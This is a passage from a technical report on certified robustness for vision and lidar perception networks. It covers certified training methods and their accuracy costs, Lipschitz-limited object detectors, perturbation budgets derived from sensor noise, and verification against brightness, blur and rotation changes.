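Zero out of ten is compatible with up to 26% of images being certifiable. De Palma (2026) ran a larger test in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, giving the verifier up to 600 seconds for each of 500 images. On CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 photographs in ten classes), the verifier certified 1.2% of the images for an attack-trained network at ε = 2/255 and none at 8/255. On TinyImageNet (64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes), it certified 17.4% at 1/255.

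The main obstacle to verification is the number of unstable neurons, since each one loosens the bounds or forces the verifier to split the problem. Mao and colleagues found that attack-based training leaves far fewer of them than ordinary training. Certified training leaves even fewer, and on MNIST at ε = 0.1, interval-based certified training left about a third as many as the better of two attack-based methods.

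### Training on the worst-case bound

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network is wrong or unsure. With two labels, the usual loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin. Certified training replaces m with a lower bound on the margin that holds over the whole perturbation set.

In the toy network from the first section, the input (0.6, 0.2) has a margin of 0.4, but at ε = 0.15 the interval bound is −0.2. The ordinary loss is therefore 0.51 and the certified loss 0.80. Suppose that training lowers the weight on x₁ from 1 to 0.2 in both neurons:

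a = ReLU(0.2x₁ + x₂)

b = ReLU(0.2x₁ − x₂)

The intervals are now [0.14, 0.50] for a and [0, 0.10] for b, so the bound is 0.04 and the proof succeeds. The certified loss has fallen to 0.67. But the margin at the unperturbed input has also fallen, from 0.4 to 0.32, which raises the ordinary loss to 0.55. The network also uses x₁ less, which lowers accuracy if x₁ helps distinguish other images.

Training a deep network at the full budget ε from the start can switch neurons off, because that is often the quickest way to lower the loss, and a neuron that is always off is hard to reactivate. Developers therefore start at ε = 0, raise it gradually to the target and continue training there. Mao and colleagues also scale the initial weights so that the intervals grow at a constant rate from layer to layer.

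### Why loose bounds can train better

Training methods based on tighter bounds often produce worse networks than plain intervals do, contrary to what one would expect. CROWN-IBP, which uses linear bounds for the final output, had mixed results in tests by Mao and colleagues on CIFAR-10. It certified 57.1% of images at a perturbation radius of 2/255, compared with 56.0% for intervals, but only 32.6% at 8/255, compared with 35.3% for intervals.

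*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites Jovanović and colleagues' explanation that tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. In CROWN, for instance, the lower line for an unstable ReLU has a slope of either 0 or 1, whichever encloses less area. A small change in a weight can flip that choice and make the bound jump, whereas interval bounds change smoothly. Intervals also become tighter as training adapts the weights to them. In the toy network, the gap between the interval bound and the true minimum shrank from 0.3 to 0.06.

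Newer methods combine attacks, which underestimate the worst-case loss, with intervals, which overestimate it. SABR finds an adversarial image and then computes intervals only for a small box around it. In the original toy network, where the true minimum margin is 0.1, intervals give −0.2 for the full box and 0.07 for a box one tenth as wide. TAPS uses intervals for the first layers and an attack for the rest, so the two errors partly cancel. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the attack loss and the interval loss.

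Using mixed losses that are not valid bounds doesn't weaken the certificates, because a sound verifier checks the finished network. Melis and colleagues used a similar mixture on TinyImageNet and varied the weight on the interval loss between 0.05% and 5%. Lowering the weight raised accuracy on unperturbed images. It also raised certified accuracy at first, but certified accuracy collapsed when the weight became too small.

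Two certified training methods from 2026 add a network trained against attacks as a teacher. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network to match the teacher's internal features. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains it to give attacked images the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the unperturbed images.

### Clean and certified accuracy

The table shows accuracy on unperturbed ("clean") images first and certified accuracy second. Mao and colleagues tuned the older methods and tested them under equal conditions, and Melis and colleagues added the newer results. All the networks except SortNet have the same seven-layer design. SortNet limits its sensitivity through its architecture. The budgets are ℓ∞ distances.

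| Training | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3% / not reported | 91.3% / not reported | 48.0% / not reported |
| Attack-based (EDAC) | 89.2% / 0 of 10 images | 79.0% / 0 of 10 images | 46.8% / 0 of 10 images |
| Intervals only | 67.5% / 56.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% | 26.8% / 19.8% |
| SABR | 77.9% / 63.6% | 52.7% / 35.3% | 30.6% / 21.0% |
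| TAPS, alone or with SABR | 77.1% / 64.2% | 50.0% / 35.3% | 30.6% / 22.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% / 64.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% | 36.0% / 27.7% |
| CC-Dist | 81.6% / 64.6% | 55.1% / 35.5% | 43.8% / 27.9% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% | 40.1% / 28.2% |
| SortNet | 67.7% / 56.9% | 54.8% / 40.4% | 25.7% / 18.2% |

On CIFAR-10, even the most accurate certifiable network makes twice as many errors on clean images as the ordinary network at 2/255, and five times as many at 8/255. De Palma also tested CC-Dist on a 64 × 64 version of ImageNet, where it reached 28.6% clean accuracy and 14.1% certified accuracy at 1/255.

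The ranking of training methods depends on how much clean accuracy the developer will give up. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares methods across the full range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. In one setting, training with plain intervals gave the best guarantees among networks with high clean accuracy, and SABR and MTL-IBP led only where certified accuracy had priority.

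### Bounds, network size or an inherent conflict?

Melis and colleagues compared each AD-CERT network with its attack-trained teacher, which has the same architecture. This comparison separates the accuracy lost by training against attacks from the further accuracy lost by making robustness provable. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, clean accuracy is 91.3% for the ordinary network, 88.7% for the teacher and 79.2% for the certifiable network, so the first loss is 2.6 points and the second is 9.5. At 8/255, the teacher reaches 73.6% and the certifiable network 53.7%, so the losses are about 18 and 20 points.

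Network size can't explain the certifiable network's lower accuracy, since the more accurate teacher has the same seven-layer architecture. A conflict between accuracy and robustness doesn't explain it either, unless the teacher is much less robust than it appears. At a perturbation size of 2/255, the teacher withstood the attacks on 72% of images, compared with 68% for the certifiable network.

The remaining explanation is the bounds, which seem to reduce accuracy during training. After certified training, the verifier leaves few images undecided. For MTL-IBP at 8/255, it certified 35.4% of images, and attacks failed on 36.0%. But interval-based training favours weights that keep the intervals tight, which restricts what the network can learn. Mao and colleagues found that the networks with the least restricted weights had the highest certified accuracy at small perturbation budgets, but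 the pattern was unclear at large ones.

A better result may be possible in theory. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that, for any continuous function, there is a ReLU network that approximates it closely and has nearly exact interval bounds. They did not prove that the network is small or that training will find it. De Palma cites later work suggesting that networks can represent more with tighter bounds than with interval bounds. De Palma also suspects that ReLU networks may be fundamentally limited at 8/255, where SortNet does better.

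Evidence is mixed on whether larger networks reduce the accuracy lost to certified training. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, MTL-IBP reached 99.2% clean accuracy, against 99.5% for ordinary training, and Mao and colleagues attribute the small gap to sufficient network capacity. However, they found that certifiable CIFAR-10 networks have many inactive neurons when the perturbation budget is large, so adding more neurons may not help.

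Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable in any robust network. If two images with different labels lie within 2ε of each other, no classifier can be correct and robust on both. Photographs of different objects are rarely that close, since at ε = 8/255 every pixel value would have to match to within 16 levels. A more plausible source of the loss is that a robust network cannot use faint textures that help to identify an object but that a change of eight levels can erase. Some images also seem intrinsically hard. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, six certified training methods all failed to yield a certificate on the same 93 of 10,000 images, whereas independent failures would have produced almost no overlap.

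### Detectors with limited sensitivity

Research on certified defenses for detectors is still at an early stage, according to *LipSSD*. The same paper describes how Nirala and Sarkar (2025) used interval bounds to train and certify a modified YOLOv2 on 128 × 128 crops of runway images under ℓ∞ perturbations. A crop is easier to search than a full image, so a fair measure of the accuracy lost to certified training would require comparing this detector with an ordinary one trained on the same crops.

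The *LipSSD* paper, from July 2026, instead limits the detector's sensitivity by construction. A network has a Lipschitz constant of L if an input change of ℓ2 size d can change its output by at most L × d. The constants of successive layers multiply, so a network whose layers all have a constant of 1 has a constant of at most 1. In such a classifier, the difference between two scores can change by at most √2 × d, so if the top score leads by 0.5, no input change smaller than 0.35 can change the label. This check takes one pass through the network, which is fast enough for real-time use. However, *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports weaker segmentation from such networks than from the best smoothed networks.

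LipSSD applies this limit to most of an SSD detector but not to the layers that output the box coordinates, and it leaves NMS unchanged. The paper therefore claims only empirical robustness. SLipSSD is a variant with a looser limit. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, first on clean images and then under the most damaging of the attacks tried:

| Detector | KITTI road scenes, ℓ2 budget 1 | LARD runways, ℓ2 budget 1 | Pascal VOC everyday photographs, ℓ2 budget 3 |
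|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SSD | 79.8% / 20.9% | 95.1% / 1.6% | 78.7% / 0.0% |
| SLipSSD | 80.0% / 53.8% | 95.4% / 15.4% | 65.1% / 7.0% |
| LipSSD | 76.8% / 65.3% | 94.8% / 20.3% | 56.6% / 16.6% |

On road scenes, LipSSD loses only 3 points of clean mAP, far less than the certifiable classifiers above lose in accuracy. It loses 22 points on Pascal VOC, which has 20 classes to KITTI's three, and this suggests that the loss depends on the difficulty of the task. The mAP figures under attack are upper limits, because a better attack could lower them. A perturbation budget of 1 is small for a 1024 × 1024 colour image, since spreading it evenly changes each value by only about a seventh of a level.

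### When is the certifiable detector safer?

Suppose that a developer must choose between an ordinary pedestrian detector and a certifiable one that misses more pedestrians in clean images. Let q be the share of encounters in which the image contains a perturbation from the certified set. The ordinary detector misses a share a of pedestrians without a perturbation and F with one. For the certifiable detector, the shares are b and c. The two detectors miss equally many pedestrians when

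q = (b − a) / ((b − a) + (F − c)).

Suppose the ordinary detector misses 10 in 10,000 pedestrians in clean images and all of them under a perturbation, while the certifiable detector misses 30 in clean images and at most 50 under the perturbation. If the perturbation comes from an attacker who always succeeds against the ordinary detector, the break-even frequency is 20 / (20 + 9,950), or about one encounter in 500. If it is instead random sensor noise under which the ordinary detector misses only 100 in 10,000, the break-even frequency rises to 20 / (20 + 50), or 29% of encounters.

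For the measured classifiers, perturbations would have to be even more frequent before certified training reduced total errors. If the ordinary network failed on every perturbed image, AD-CERT would match its overall accuracy when 16% of images were perturbed on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 51% at 8/255 and 22% on TinyImageNet. AD-CERT might never match the overall accuracy of its attack-trained teacher at 2/255. The teacher is more accurate on clean images and withstands more attacks, so AD-CERT can be safer only if the attacks missed counterexamples for the teacher on at least 4% of the test images. A developer who chooses AD-CERT over the teacher gives up accuracy for a proven limit on the number of failures.

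Only perturbations inside the certified set count towards q, so most rain and fog doesn't count at these budgets. Certified training sometimes also helps against perturbations outside the set. Mao and colleagues tested MNIST classifiers on 15 kinds of corruption and found that certified training did better than ordinary training on many of them, but not on changes in brightness, which every road camera encounters. For attacks, q also depends on how many people attempt them, and it may rise once a method becomes known.

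### Using both networks

A developer can use both detectors by running the certifiable one as a second channel beside the accurate one and having the vehicle brake if either reports a pedestrian. The pair misses a pedestrian only when both detectors do, so in the illustration it misses at most 10 in 10,000 pedestrians in clean images and at most 50 in 10,000 under a perturbation, however strongly the detectors' errors are correlated. If the errors were independent, the pair would miss 0.03 in 10,000 pedestrians in clean images, but the shared failures on MNIST make independence a poor assumption.

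If the second detector is certified to report the pedestrian, so is the pair, because the accurate detector can only add boxes. The software that merges the two lists has to preserve this property. Running NMS on the combined list could violate it by deleting the certified box in favor of a higher-scoring one from the accurate detector.

False alarms add up in the same way. If each detector reported a false pedestrian in 0.8% of frames, the pair could do so in up to 1.6%, which would exceed a limit of 1% like the one Hawkins sets for stop signs. The arrangement also works less well when neither answer is clearly more cautious. If one network reads a speed limit of 30 and the other 80, the vehicle can slow down, but doing so on a motorway creates another hazard.

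## Camera and lidar noise: deriving a perturbation budget from the sensor

Certified training is useful only if real inputs often fall inside the certified set, and that depends on ε. Researchers mostly choose ε by convention. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) describes norms and budgets in common use on popular benchmarks. A developer who wants to claim that a detector tolerates its own camera's noise can't rely on convention, because the claim holds only if that noise lies inside S(x). ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) similarly describes checking, for formal methods, whether changed conditions "still belong to the domain where the properties are provable".

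No verification paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to derive ε from sensor measurements. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) picks ε for each image with a procedure similar to binary search, lowering it after a counterexample and raising it after a proof. This produces hard problems for comparing verifiers, but the resulting ε is unrelated to any camera. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) calls one of its perturbation sets "sensor rupture". It changes a 32 × 32 block of a robot's depth image by up to 0.3, which seems to be a round number rather than a measured value.

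An aviation study, *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024), comes a little closer to deriving a budget from the sensor. It lists thermal noise, shot noise and low light as reasons to verify against noise, and finds the classifier much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. But the perturbation budgets it uses for 1,145 images are evenly spaced from 0 to 0.2.

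### Noise in raw camera data

A camera pixel counts electrons released by light. Light arrives at random, so the count fluctuates even if the scene is perfectly still. This shot noise has a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average count. EMVA (2021), the European Machine Vision Association, gives the total noise of a pixel in its Standard 1288:

σ² = K²(μ + σ_d²) + 1/12

Here μ is the average number of electrons released by light, σ_d is the sensor's electronic noise in electrons, including read noise, and K is the number of brightness levels per electron. The 1/12 comes from rounding to whole levels.

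To measure these values, engineers point the camera at an even light source and take two images at each of many exposures. The noise variance is half the variance of the difference between the two images. It increases linearly with average brightness, with slope K.

Anything that stays the same in both images cancels out. That includes fixed-pattern noise, which arises because each pixel has a slightly different offset and sensitivity. If sensitivity varies by 1%, a pixel with 5,000 electrons is typically off by 50 electrons, in the same direction in every frame. Other noise affects many pixels together, such as row noise, which shifts whole rows. *Characterisation of CMOS Image Sensor Performance in Low Light Automotive Applications* (2020) measured the row noise caused by feeding electrical noise into the power supply of an OmniVision sensor with its lens covered.

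### A budget for one frame

Suppose a pixel can hold 10,000 electrons and the camera maps this range to 255 levels. A half-bright pixel then has 5,000 electrons and shot noise of √5,000 ≈ 71 electrons, or 1.8 levels. Read noise of 5 electrons, or 0.13 levels, would add almost nothing.

A 1920 × 1080 frame has 2.07 million pixels. If all are half bright and their noise is independent, the largest deviation in a typical frame is about five standard deviations, or 9 levels. An ℓ∞ ball around the noise-free image therefore needs an ε of about 9/255 to contain the noisy one. The figure changes with the circumstances:

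| Situation | Standard deviation (levels) | ε needed (levels) |
|---|---|---|
| One frame, compared with the noise-free image | 1.8 | 9 |
| One frame, compared with another recorded frame | 2.5 | 13 |
| All frames in an hour at ten per second | 1.8 | 12 |
| One frame at night, with 16 times the gain | 7.2 | nearly 40 |
| One frame, after averaging blocks of 3 × 3 pixels | 0.6 | 3 |

The second row usually applies, because developers certify recorded images, which already contain noise. At night the camera amplifies a weaker signal, so the noise takes up more of the brightness scale. Averaging reduces the noise, for example when software shrinks an image for a detector.

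The largest budget in the earlier comparison of certified classifiers was 8/255, at which the best network had a certified accuracy of 40% on images of 32 × 32 pixels. In the full-size frame, noise would still exceed that budget at about 19 pixels. It would exceed 2/255, the larger budget in the YOLO sampling experiments, at 27% of the pixels.

The ℓ2 size of the noise is its standard deviation times the square root of the number of pixel values. With values scaled from 0 to 1, this is 0.0071 × 1,440, or about 10. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) reports a certified accuracy of 71.1% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 and 13.1% at 3.0. Comparing images of equal size is fairer, and the same camera noise in a 224 × 224 colour image would have a size of only 2.7, but most of the certificates still don't reach that far.

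### What else the ball contains

These classifiers handle camera noise easily. One smoothed classifier in the same paper adds noise 35 times as strong as the camera's and still labels 82.8% of the images correctly. Certifying a ball that contains the camera noise is still hard, because the ball also contains changes that the noise would almost never produce.

For example, the ball with ε = 9/255 includes the image in which every pixel is 9 levels brighter. Under independent noise, the average brightness of the frame has a standard deviation of about 0.001 levels, so a shift of 9 levels is some 7,200 standard deviations. The ℓ2 ball of radius 10 is worse, because it contains images in which a red traffic light, ten pixels wide and ten high, has turned green. In raw data, each pixel records one colour, so the change affects about 25 red and 50 green pixels by at most 1 each, which gives a distance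 of at most √75 ≈ 8.7. A detector robust over the whole ball would have to report a red light where the image shows a green one.

A smaller certificate can still be informative about noise if we assume that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) links the error rate under random noise to the distance to the nearest error. Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ crosses a flat boundary at distance d with probability Φ(−d/σ). For the example camera, an ℓ2 radius of 0.034 would keep that probability below one in a million. Real boundaries are curved, so this is an estimate and not a proof.

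A perturbation set that matched the sensor noise more closely would also help. *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs* (2017) notes that most denoising methods ignore the dependence of noise on brightness, and an ordinary norm ball doesn't account for it either. In the example camera, a pixel with 100 electrons has shot noise of 0.26 levels, a tenth of the shot noise in a fully bright pixel. Bound propagation can use a different ε for each pixel with no extra computation, so a developer could set each ε to about five standard deviations of that pixel's noise. This would remove many irrelevant changes from dark scenes, although the coordinated ones would remain.

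### After the image processor

The calculation holds for raw data, where, according to *YOND* (2025), noise has stable, well-defined characteristics that engineers can calibrate. But most perception networks receive processed images. EMVA warns that its linear model does not apply after demosaicing, denoising or edge sharpening, because these steps make pixels dependent on one another.

Demosaicing fills in the two colours that each pixel did not record. A simple method estimates the green value at a red pixel by averaging its four green neighbours. This halves the noise but gives it a correlation of 0.5 with the noise in each neighbour. Denoising removes fine grain and tends to leave broader blotches. Compression represents each block of pixels as a sum of wave patterns and rounds their strengths, so a single rounding error changes the whole block.

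Correlation makes coordinated changes more likely. With independent noise of 1.8 levels, the average over a patch of 100 pixels varies by 0.18 levels. If every pair of pixels in the patch had a correlation of 0.1, it would vary by 0.6 levels. *Real-world Noisy Image Denoising* (2018) concludes that no explicit distribution can describe real noise, which the camera's processing makes much more complex. *Performance Characterization of Modern Image Sensors and Cameras* states that the simple linear model no longer suffices for a growing number of cameras. EMVA therefore publishes a more general version of its standard, which doesn't require raw data.

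A developer could avoid modelling the noise by measuring it at the network's input. The camera would record a still scene through the vehicle's own image processor, and each frame would serve as a random draw for a sampled guarantee. Collecting the 4,600 failure-free draws needed to bound the failure share at 0.1% would take under eight minutes at ten frames per second. The recording would cover only one scene, light level and sensor temperature. A hotter sensor has more dark current, which adds noise.

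### How far away fog and dirt are

Weather and lighting change an image far more than sensor noise does. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced a widely used test with 15 kinds of artificial corruption at five levels of severity. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) measured how far these corruptions move CIFAR-10 images. An ℓ∞ ball that contains a corrupted image must have an ε at least as large as the root-mean-square change per value, which follows from the ℓ2 distance:

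| Corruption | Mean ℓ2 distance, mildest | Mean ℓ2 distance, most severe | Smallest possible ε, mildest (levels) | Smallest possible ε, most severe (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.43 | 2.98 | 2 | 14 |
| Brightness | 2.26 | 12.95 | 10 | 60 |
| Contrast | 2.80 | 9.51 | 13 | 44 |
| Fog | 2.81 | 10.20 | 13 | 47 |
| Snow | 2.92 | 12.17 | 13 | 56 |
| Frost | 6.86 | 10.26 | 32 | 47 |

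The example camera's noise would have an ℓ2 size of only 0.4 in images this small. The CIFAR-10 certificates in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* extend to a radius of 1.0 at most, so even the mildest corruptions in the table, except defocus blur, are well outside that radius.

These corruptions are synthetic and don't include rain, glare or a dirty lens, but the size of such effects can be estimated roughly. A 10% longer exposure brightens a half-bright pixel by 13 levels. Across the 1920 × 1080 frame, this change has an ℓ2 size of 72, seven times that of the noise. A patch of dirt that blackens 1% of the same frame has the same ℓ2 size, but changes each affected pixel by about 128 levels. Glare that saturates a half-bright pixel also changes it by about 128 levels.

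Enlarging the ball doesn't solve the problem, because any ℓ∞ ball small enough to exclude changes that turn one object into another also excludes many harmless corruptions. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) compares these object changes with 150 corruptions of ImageNet photographs. Gaussian noise, motion blur and stronger colours can each change some pixel value by 240 levels and leave the object recognizable.

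Muthukumar and colleagues propose a set of allowed changes whose limits depend on direction. For each image, they draw lines towards training images of other classes and limit the change along each line. Changes in other directions can be large. The limits are linear, which suits many verifiers, but the paper uses them for attacks, not proofs. The limits also come from a sample of training images and a rule of thumb (half the distance to each), so nothing guarantees that every image in the set still shows the same object. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that researchers still lack a proper mathematical description of the plausible changes for most common corruptions. The next section covers two exceptions, brightness and blur.

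### Does robustness in a small ball help in bad weather?

A network might withstand fog that its certificate doesn't cover, but the evidence on whether attack-based training helps is mixed. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* reports that training within an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 gave the best average accuracy on corrupted images, although most of the corruptions are more than 20 times as large. This kind of training reduced accuracy in fog and at low contrast, even at the smallest radius tried. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports that it lowered accuracy on severe contrast changes from about 85% to 55%.

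*Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) trained classifiers at twelve budgets, presumably in pixel levels. Four of the results show the pattern:

| Training budget | Accuracy in snow | Accuracy in fog | Accuracy under brightness changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 73.2% | 82.0% |
| 1 | 84.9% | 75.6% | 90.6% |
| 8 | 77.9% | 58.5% | 80.0% |
| 12 | 71.4% | 53.1% | 72.6% |

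Training with a small perturbation budget ε helped in all three conditions. At ε = 8, however, the network was 15 points worse in fog than the ordinary network, so a developer who trained for a larger ε because it looked more impressive could end up with a less safe vehicle.

*Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) computed the average certified radius of smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers on corrupted images, counting wrong answers as zero. The radius changed much less under noise, pixelation and compression than under fog, frost, snow and changes in brightness or contrast, which reduced it by up to 54%. Other robust networks remained accurate on these images, so their difficulty alone does not explain the drop. A likely reason is that training on fine-grained noise for smoothing teaches a network to rely on broad patterns of light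 and dark, which fog weakens. Training on more varied distortions reduced the problem.

Other work suggests that robustness to attacks is largely separate from robustness to corrupted images or changed conditions. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), narrowing one layer of a vision transformer reduced its accuracy on corrupted images from 77.2% to 50.2%, but its robustness to attacks was low throughout. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) acknowledges that attack-based training can make a network less robust to a change of conditions, but identifies exceptions at small perturbation budgets.

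Even tests with artificial fog may be weak evidence of performance on real roads. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared robustness to artificial changes with robustness to natural differences between datasets. The eight correlations ranged from −0.26 to 0.61, and most were weak. All of these studies concern classifiers, so results for road detectors could differ. A developer still has no basis for treating a norm-ball certificate as evidence about fog, and needs tests in real fog.

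### Lidar

A lidar times the return of each laser pulse, so an error of one nanosecond shifts the measured point by 15 cm along the beam. If the range error has a standard deviation of 2 cm and a scan has 100,000 points, the largest error in a typical scan is about 9 cm, so a budget of 9 cm per point would cover it. As with a camera, that budget would also allow coordinated changes, such as moving every point on a car 9 cm closer.

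Missing returns don't fit into a norm ball, because they change the number of points. If any 20 of 1,000 points may vanish, a verifier that checked every combination would have to cover about 10⁴¹ cases. Rain, snow and fog can also reflect a pulse before it reaches an object. If a raindrop 5 metres away reflects a pulse that would have hit a car at 60 metres, the range error is 55 metres, about 600 times the budget.

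*Hi-ALPS* (Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari, 2025) tested six lidar detectors on increasingly harmful changes to their input. The detectors withstood shifts of random points in random directions, which resemble range error. None withstood shifts of random points towards the centre of the object, or the addition and removal of points. These failures did not require a sophisticated attack, because the changes were not tailored to the detectors. A guarantee based on random range errors would therefore leave out the weather effects that seem most likely to matter, such as added and missing points.

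### An automated-parking agent

Bellotti, Berta and colleagues applied the verifier Marabou to a network that parks a simulated car (*Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*). The network receives 61 lidar distances from each of five successive time steps, plus vehicle signals, and controls the throttle, brake, steering and gear direction. They chose three situations with a risk of collision and defined two dangerous commands for each, such as strong acceleration to the left.

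Marabou reported that, without noise, the network gave none of the six commands. Each query fixed the input to a single recorded situation, so running the network once would have given the same answer. For the noise tests, Bellotti and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy versions of the input at each setting and checked them one by one. These are random tests, even though a formal verifier carried them out, and they do not certify any set of inputs. If all 1,000 versions passed, they would support a sampled guarantee, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.3% of such noise triggers the command.

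In one test with Gaussian noise, the network gave the dangerous command, a throttle of 0.9 or more combined with a sharp left turn, in 11% of cases. Stronger noise often made the car stay where it was, which reduced the number of violations. In that test the trend reversed at a noise intensity of 0.6, on inputs that run from −1 to 1. If 0.6 is the standard deviation, it is 30% of the full input range, far more than a distance error of a few centimetres. The property is also narrow, since the same turn with a throttle of 0.89 would pass.

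Bellotti and colleagues leave proofs over ranges of inputs to future work. Such a proof may be feasible for this network because its input has only 305 lidar values. Each distance would vary within the sensor's measured range error, and Marabou would search all combinations of distances for one that produces a dangerous command.

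## Brightness, blur and camera motion: certifying changes with physical meaning

A norm ball large enough to contain a brighter exposure also contains many images that no exposure setting would produce. A semantic perturbation set leaves them out. It describes the change by a function g with a few parameters θ, and the certificate becomes:

For all θ in Θ, P(f(g(x, θ))) holds.

Θ is a small range, such as exposures between 90% and 110% of the recorded one. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, give an example of why the ball is a poor substitute. A brightened copy of a handwritten digit was at distance 17.16 from the original, while a copy with random noise, whose correct label is less clear, was at 16.02. Any ball centred on the original that contains the brightened copy therefore also contains the noisy one.

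### Brightness and contrast as an extra layer

Scaling an image's contrast by μ and shifting its brightness by ν changes a pixel value xᵢ to μxᵢ + ν. The image is fixed, so xᵢ is a constant, and the formula is a linear layer whose only inputs are μ and ν. Kouvaros and Lomuscio put this layer in front of the network and verify the combined network, so the verifier searches over two inputs instead of thousands.

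The toy network from the first section shows why a large change can be easy to certify. At (0.6, 0.2), scaling both inputs by μ gives scores of 0.8μ and 0.4μ, so the margin is 0.4μ. If μ ranges from 0.1 to 1.9, the first input changes by up to 0.54, but the margin never falls below 0.04. A norm-ball certificate fails as soon as ε exceeds 0.2. Linear bound propagation proves the contrast property in one step. Plain interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.68 on the margin over the whole range, so it fails there, but it succeeds if the verifier cuts the range of μ into five slices, each ending at about 1.8 times its starting value.

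Queries with few parameters are easier to settle, but the network may still turn out not to be robust. Kouvaros and Lomuscio tested 100 correctly classified digits on a network with 1,481 nodes. With ν between 0.01 and 0.03 and contrast within 1% of the original, their verifier settled all 100 queries in about a second each and found only two images robust. The network may be less fragile than this result suggests, because their encoding can also let every pixel change independently by up to a set amount, for a reason explained below, and they don't report the amount used in these tests.

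The model μx + ν describes exposure changes in raw camera data as long as no pixel saturates, because a longer exposure multiplies every value by the same factor. Saturation is simple to add, since ReLU(y) − ReLU(y − 1) clips a value y to the range from 0 to 1, though each clipped pixel may give the verifier another unstable neuron. Image processors also apply a tone curve. If the curve raises each value to the power 0.45, 10% more light still scales the whole image, by about 4.4%. But many processors brighten dark regions more than light ones, and then no single μ fits the whole frame.

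### Blur

A blurred pixel is a weighted average of its neighbours, and the list of weights is called a kernel. Suppose that horizontal motion smears each point over three pixels. With a blur strength θ between 0 and 1, the new value is

(1 − θ)xᵢ + θ(xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁)/3.

The average on the right is a known number for a given image, so this is again a linear layer, now with θ as its only input. Brückner and Lomuscio developed this approach in 2025 for camera shake, box blur and sharpening. IoUCert also uses a single blur parameter in its runway results for motion blur.

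Blending is unrealistic for long streaks. Halfway between a sharp image and a nine-pixel streak, the formula gives a faint sharp copy over the full streak, whereas a camera that moved half as far would record only a shorter streak. The developer can avoid this by blending only between neighbouring odd lengths, such as 1 and 3 pixels or 3 and 5. For steady motion along a row of pixels, these blends reproduce the intermediate streaks exactly, so four queries cover every length up to nine pixels.

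### Rotation and the values between pixels

Shifting an image by whole pixels only moves its values. Kouvaros and Lomuscio encode each shift as a separate case. Shifts of up to one pixel in each direction give nine cases. With a limit of 200 seconds per digit, the verifier reached a result for only five of the 100 digits, and none of the five was robust.

Rotation is harder because the rotated pixels land between the original ones. Software usually computes each value by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. As the angle changes, both the weights and the set of nearest pixels change, so the pixel's value follows a curve with kinks. Kouvaros and Lomuscio found an exact encoding too slow and instead let each pixel vary within a small norm ball, which allows the free movement mentioned above. The ball must be large enough to contain all the interpolated values,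 and it also includes many of the irrelevant images that g was meant to exclude.

DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, instead bounds each pixel's value by functions of the rotation angle. Batten and colleagues tightened the bounds in 2024 by using several line segments per pixel. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, which samples the curve of pixel value against angle and fits a line just below the samples. The curve may still dip below the line between two samples, so the program needs a limit on how fast the gap between line and curve can change. If the two meet at both ends of a 0.1° interval and the gap changes by at most 0.4 per degree, the curve dips at most 0.02 below the line. Lowering the line by 0.02 makes it a valid bound, and halving the interval would reduce the correction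 to 0.01. The same steps give an upper bound, and the verifier passes both bounds through the network.

### Smoothing over the parameters

Randomized smoothing also works with physical parameters. *TSS* (2020) adds the random noise to the parameters of the transformation, so the certified radius for a shift, for example, is measured in pixels moved instead of ℓ2 distance. The proof is simplest when two changes in a row equal a single change of the same type. *TSS* notes that shifts have this property if reflected image content fills the empty edge, but not if the edge is black, because shifting left and back would then erase part of the image.

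Rotating a stored image twice doesn't give exactly the same result as rotating it once by the total angle, because each rotation interpolates and rounds the pixel values again. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) handles this by bounding the interpolation error. Two Gaussian blurs combine into a wider Gaussian blur, but two box blurs don't make a box blur. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to transformations that don't combine in this way, and reports lower certified accuracy for them than for the simpler ones.

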